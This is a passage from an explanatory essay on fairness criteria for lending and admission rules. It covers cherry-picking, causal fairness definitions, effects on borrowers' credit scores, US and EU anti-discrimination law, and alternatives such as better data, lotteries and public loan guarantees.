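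This is *cherry-picking*, which Favier and Calders define as accepting one member of a group while rejecting another who is more likely to succeed. It can waste places and reinforce prejudice. If an employer meets an age target by hiring the weaker of two young candidates, colleagues who already think young people are lazy will think their view has been confirmed.

People usually treat cherry-picking as a trick by somebody who wants to evade a fairness rule. Favier and Calders prove that an honest search for the best rule can produce it too. Whether this happens depends on the criterion:

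- For equal selection rates, equal approval among people with Y = 1, or equal approval among people with Y = 0, there is always a best rule that does not cherry-pick. This holds for any measure of performance that never falls when decisions improve.
- Other criteria compare a measure that rises with every additional correct decision, whether an acceptance or a refusal. The share of accepted people who succeed is one such measure. For these criteria, there are always some groups and some measure of performance for which every best rule cherry-picks.

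Favier and Calders conclude from this that treating fairness purely as an optimisation problem is "disingenuous and potentially dangerous". Their theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because it proves that bad cases exist, not that they are common. A regulator could also forbid cherry-picking by adding a constraint, then optimise as before. An auditor could test for cherry-picking by checking whether the chance of acceptance ever falls as p rises within a group. The result also does not count against separate thresholds as such. Favier and Calders call lowering the threshold for women the correct ethical solution to the university's problem.

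### Policies that every admissions officer would reject

Some researchers define fairness by what would have happened in other circumstances. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, examine several such definitions, using admission to a college with limited places:

- *Counterfactual equalised odds* requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if the college admitted them, and also among those who would not.
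- *Conditional principal fairness* requires equal rates among applicants who would have the same results after admission and the same results after rejection. It can also require them to share certain features.
- *Counterfactual fairness* requires that an applicant's chance of admission would have been the same if their race had been different.
- *Path-specific fairness* applies that test only to some of the ways in which race can affect the decision, such as unequal access to test preparation.

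They consider decision makers who all want more graduates and differ only in how much they value diversity. For almost every population, given any policy that meets one of these definitions, there is another policy open to the college that all these decision makers would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the alternatives produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

An efficient policy can satisfy counterfactual equalised odds only by coincidence. The criterion requires two groups to have equal admission rates, both among applicants who would graduate and among those who would not. An efficient policy uses one threshold per group. Once the college sets one group's threshold, it must set the other's to equalise the rates among future graduates, and the number of places then fixes both. The college therefore can't adjust the thresholds to equalise the rates among applicants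 who would not graduate. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equal error rates.

Path-specific fairness can be even more restrictive. In the simulation, it forces the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test scores. The definition requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people they might have been with a different race. The applicant with the highest chance can meet this requirement only if all those counterparts have the same chance. If a change of race could turn any test score into any other, then everyone must have that chance. But if it would shift every score by the same fixed amount, the college could satisfy the definition with thresholds that differ by that amount.

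The theorem requires decision makers to agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. Applicants' values must be spread continuously, without large clusters at one value. For conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, the features used for comparison must also take a limited number of values, and every group must have members at the relevant values. Even under these conditions, the theorem covers "almost every" population, which allows for mathematically negligible exceptions.

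A weaker definition, *counterfactual predictive parity*, compares only rejected applicants and requires that the same share of them in each group would have graduated. Some efficient policies can meet it, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that none can in a common type of case, where graduation chances follow a standard bell-like distribution in both groups and the group the college wants to favour has a lower average.

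Someone who believes that race should never influence admission through unequal schooling, whatever the effect on graduation and diversity, is not in the family of decision makers. That person could accept fewer graduates and a less diverse class to protect a right. The theorem is a bigger problem for people who support these definitions because they expect them to help disadvantaged applicants. It also supports using separate thresholds, since every efficient policy in this setting uses them.

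### What happens to the borrowers afterwards

Maximin and minimum-level rules count each new loan as a benefit, but a loan can leave the borrower worse off. Liu and colleagues therefore ask how a lending rule changes the average credit score of the group it is meant to protect. In their simulation, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the score on average if p is above 150/225, or about 0.67. With the original loan table, the expected results for the bank and the borrower are as follows:

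| | p = 0.95 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank's expected gain** | 75 | 25 | −50 | −150 |
| **Expected change in the borrower's score** | 63.75 | 41.25 | 7.5 | −37.5 |

Applicants with p between 0.67 and 0.8 would gain from loans that the bank refuses, so a constraint that makes the bank lend to them can help. In group 2, lending to the 300 people with p = 0.70 raises the average change in score from 21 points to about 23. If the bank also lends to the 300 people with p = 0.50, the average falls to 12, which is worse than with no constraint. Levelling down leaves group 2's average at 21 and reduces group 1's from about 38 to about 26.

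Liu and colleagues prove that requiring a bank to approve the same share of each group, or the same share of those in each group who would repay, can make the protected group's average score rise, stagnate or fall. A bank with no such requirement never lowers that average if every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. This condition is realistic for many loans, since a lender can lose the whole sum but earns only the interest.

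Requiring equal selection rates is most dangerous for a small minority, because the bank loses less by lending to a few risky people in the minority than by refusing many good customers in the majority. Requiring equal approval rates among repayers can instead lead the bank to lend too little to the minority. Suppose 40% of a small minority have p = 0.95 and the rest have p = 0.05, while 60% of the majority have p = 0.85 and the rest have p = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the bank lends to a smaller share of the minority but approves about 93% of its repayers, compared with 63% in the majority. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise these rates is to refuse reliable applicants in the minority.

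The simulation used the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had studied, for black and white borrowers only. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, as in the loan table, equal selection rates lowered the average score of black borrowers. Equal approval among repayers raised it about as much as no constraint did. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered it. The bank's own threshold was then about 0.91, so it could lend to many more people before reaching those whom a loan would probably harm.

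The simulation covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal does not affect a credit score. Over a longer period, a constraint may do more good. Liu and colleagues cite a labour market model by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, in which equal hiring rates in a temporary job market lead to lasting equality in the permanent one.

If the bank can predict how loans affect borrowers, it does not need to match rates between groups. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the protected group's average score as far as possible within a fixed limit on lost profit. The best rule is again a threshold, and it never goes below the point where loans start to harm borrowers. With a limit of 7,500, the bank would lend to 150 more people in group 2 with p = 0.70, as under the maximin rule. Their scores would rise by 7.5 points on average, a small benefit for the lost profit.

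### The law in the United States

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment* (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) from *disparate impact* (using a neutral rule that harms one group more, without sufficient justification). Openly setting a lower threshold for one race is disparate treatment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly bans using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard also makes the thresholds in Nilforoshan and colleagues' example unlawful for most American colleges.

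ECOA makes an important exception for special purpose credit programmes, which can serve people who would otherwise probably not get credit. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in April 2026 stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a programme if a for-profit organisation offers it or takes part in it.

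The same rule changed the law on disparate impact. For decades, the regulation that implements ECOA had recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable without intending to discriminate. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act contains no language about effects and that the test rested only on reports by congressional committees. In one of those reports, from 1976, a Senate committee said that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

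The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are challenging the rule in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog on financial law, reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and expects the loser to appeal.

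The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under other statutes, covering employment and housing, so mortgage lenders still face them under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards, car loans and personal loans among the products most affected by the change, and notes that state laws still apply. An American bank that issues credit cards therefore cannot openly use racial thresholds to close a gap in approval rates, and under the CFPB's reading of ECOA it has no federal duty to close the gap.

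### The law in the European Union

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 and a 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women cover access to goods and services, including loans. A consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, extends borrowers' protection to discrimination on other grounds, such as age and disability.

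Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and accurate statistics are generally no defence. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums where data showed different risks. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful only if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

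The race and sex directives both allow positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but the court has limited this. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for women among equally qualified candidates if the employer also considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. Group thresholds look more like the Swedish rule, because they accept people with lower p from one group ahead of people with higher p from another. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias, but it does not exempt group thresholds from these limits on positive action.

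### Less discriminatory alternatives

A rule that disadvantages one group is hard to justify if another rule would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap. American employment law lets a claimant win by showing that the employer refused to adopt such an alternative, and whether one exists also matters under the European test of necessity. Wilms and Heitz suggest using the Pareto frontier to find out, since a decision maker whose rule lies well inside the frontier could have done better.

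The frontier consists of group-specific thresholds, which the law may forbid. In the two-group example, separate thresholds narrow the gap in selection rates at a cost of 250 per percentage point. A bank that considers only p has to narrow the gap by refusing people with p = 0.85 in both groups, which costs 1,250 per point. A court that compared the bank with the full frontier would therefore blame it for not using an alternative that might be illegal. A fairer comparison would include only rules that the bank could lawfully adopt.

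Leaving the group label out of a model does not settle whether using the model is lawful. In Wilms and Heitz's census test, a model that did not use the label still approximated group thresholds. They ask whether such a model should count as discriminatory if explicit group thresholds do, and what this means for the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

The model treats any two people with the same features alike, which is a reason to distinguish it from explicit group thresholds. But its developers used group membership in training to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, and the result for people with equal p is similar. The model also helps the disadvantaged group less precisely, because someone in that group whose features are typical of the other group may face the higher threshold, while someone in the other group may benefit from the lower one.

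Existing cases support different answers. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a city had treated firefighters differently because of race when it discarded a promotion test over the racial pattern of its results. To justify this, the city would have needed strong evidence that using the test would make it liable for disparate impact. This suggests that a neutral procedure can be unlawful if its designers chose it for its racial effect. The EU's Court of Justice treats refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. That reasoning applies less well to a model that combines many features, each only loosely related to the group. Using such a model may be easier to classify as indirect discrimination, which a lender can try to justify.

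### Other ways to narrow the gap

A bank can sometimes narrow the gap by learning more about the group it now refuses. Suppose records of rent payments divide the 300 people in group 2 with p = 0.70 into 150 with p = 0.90 and 150 with p = 0.50. The bank can then lend to the first 150 and expect to gain 7,500. Under the maximin rule, the bank also lent to 150 of these people, but it chose them at random, and the loans cost it 7,500. With better information, the bank can halve the gap to 15 points, keep one threshold for everyone, and avoid lending to people who would probably be harmed. This works only if the bank can find such information without intruding too far into people's lives. New data may also show that some people who now get loans are bad risks.

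When candidates are nearly equal, a lottery can replace a ranking that the data hardly support. Suppose the bank has money for 100 more loans and 300 remaining applicants. Half have p = 0.86, and two thirds of these are in group 1. The other half have p = 0.84, and two thirds of these are in group 2. If the bank lends only to people with p = 0.86, about 67 of the loans go to group 1. If it draws names from all 300, about 50 go to each group, and the bank's expected gain falls from 3,000 to 2,500. The real loss may be smaller, because few models can reliably distinguish 0.84 from 0.86.

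Everyone in the lottery has the same chance, which respects the individual claims that Diamond's coin toss was meant to protect. But a lottery narrows the gap between groups only if the disadvantaged group has many members just below the cut-off. Extending it to people with very different probabilities quickly reduces expected utility, and a lottery among all applicants is the useless policy that path-specific fairness required of the college.

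The bank can also change what it offers. If smaller instalments over a longer period raised the chance of repayment from 0.70 to 0.82 at the same profit, the bank would gain an expected 10 on each loan. It would need an experiment to test whether they do. Just making the loan smaller is not enough, because the threshold stays at 0.8.

A public guarantee covering half of each loss would reduce the bank's loss on a default from 400 to 200 and lower its threshold to about 0.67. The bank could then lend to everyone with p = 0.70 in both groups, raising selection rates to 90% and 70%, with an expected gain of 10 on each of these loans. The guarantee would cost taxpayers an expected 60 per loan, or 30,000 for the 500 new borrowers. The combined expected loss to the bank and taxpayers would still be 50 per loan, the same as the bank's expected loss without the guarantee, but the public would bear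 the cost and no applicant would lose a loan to offset it.
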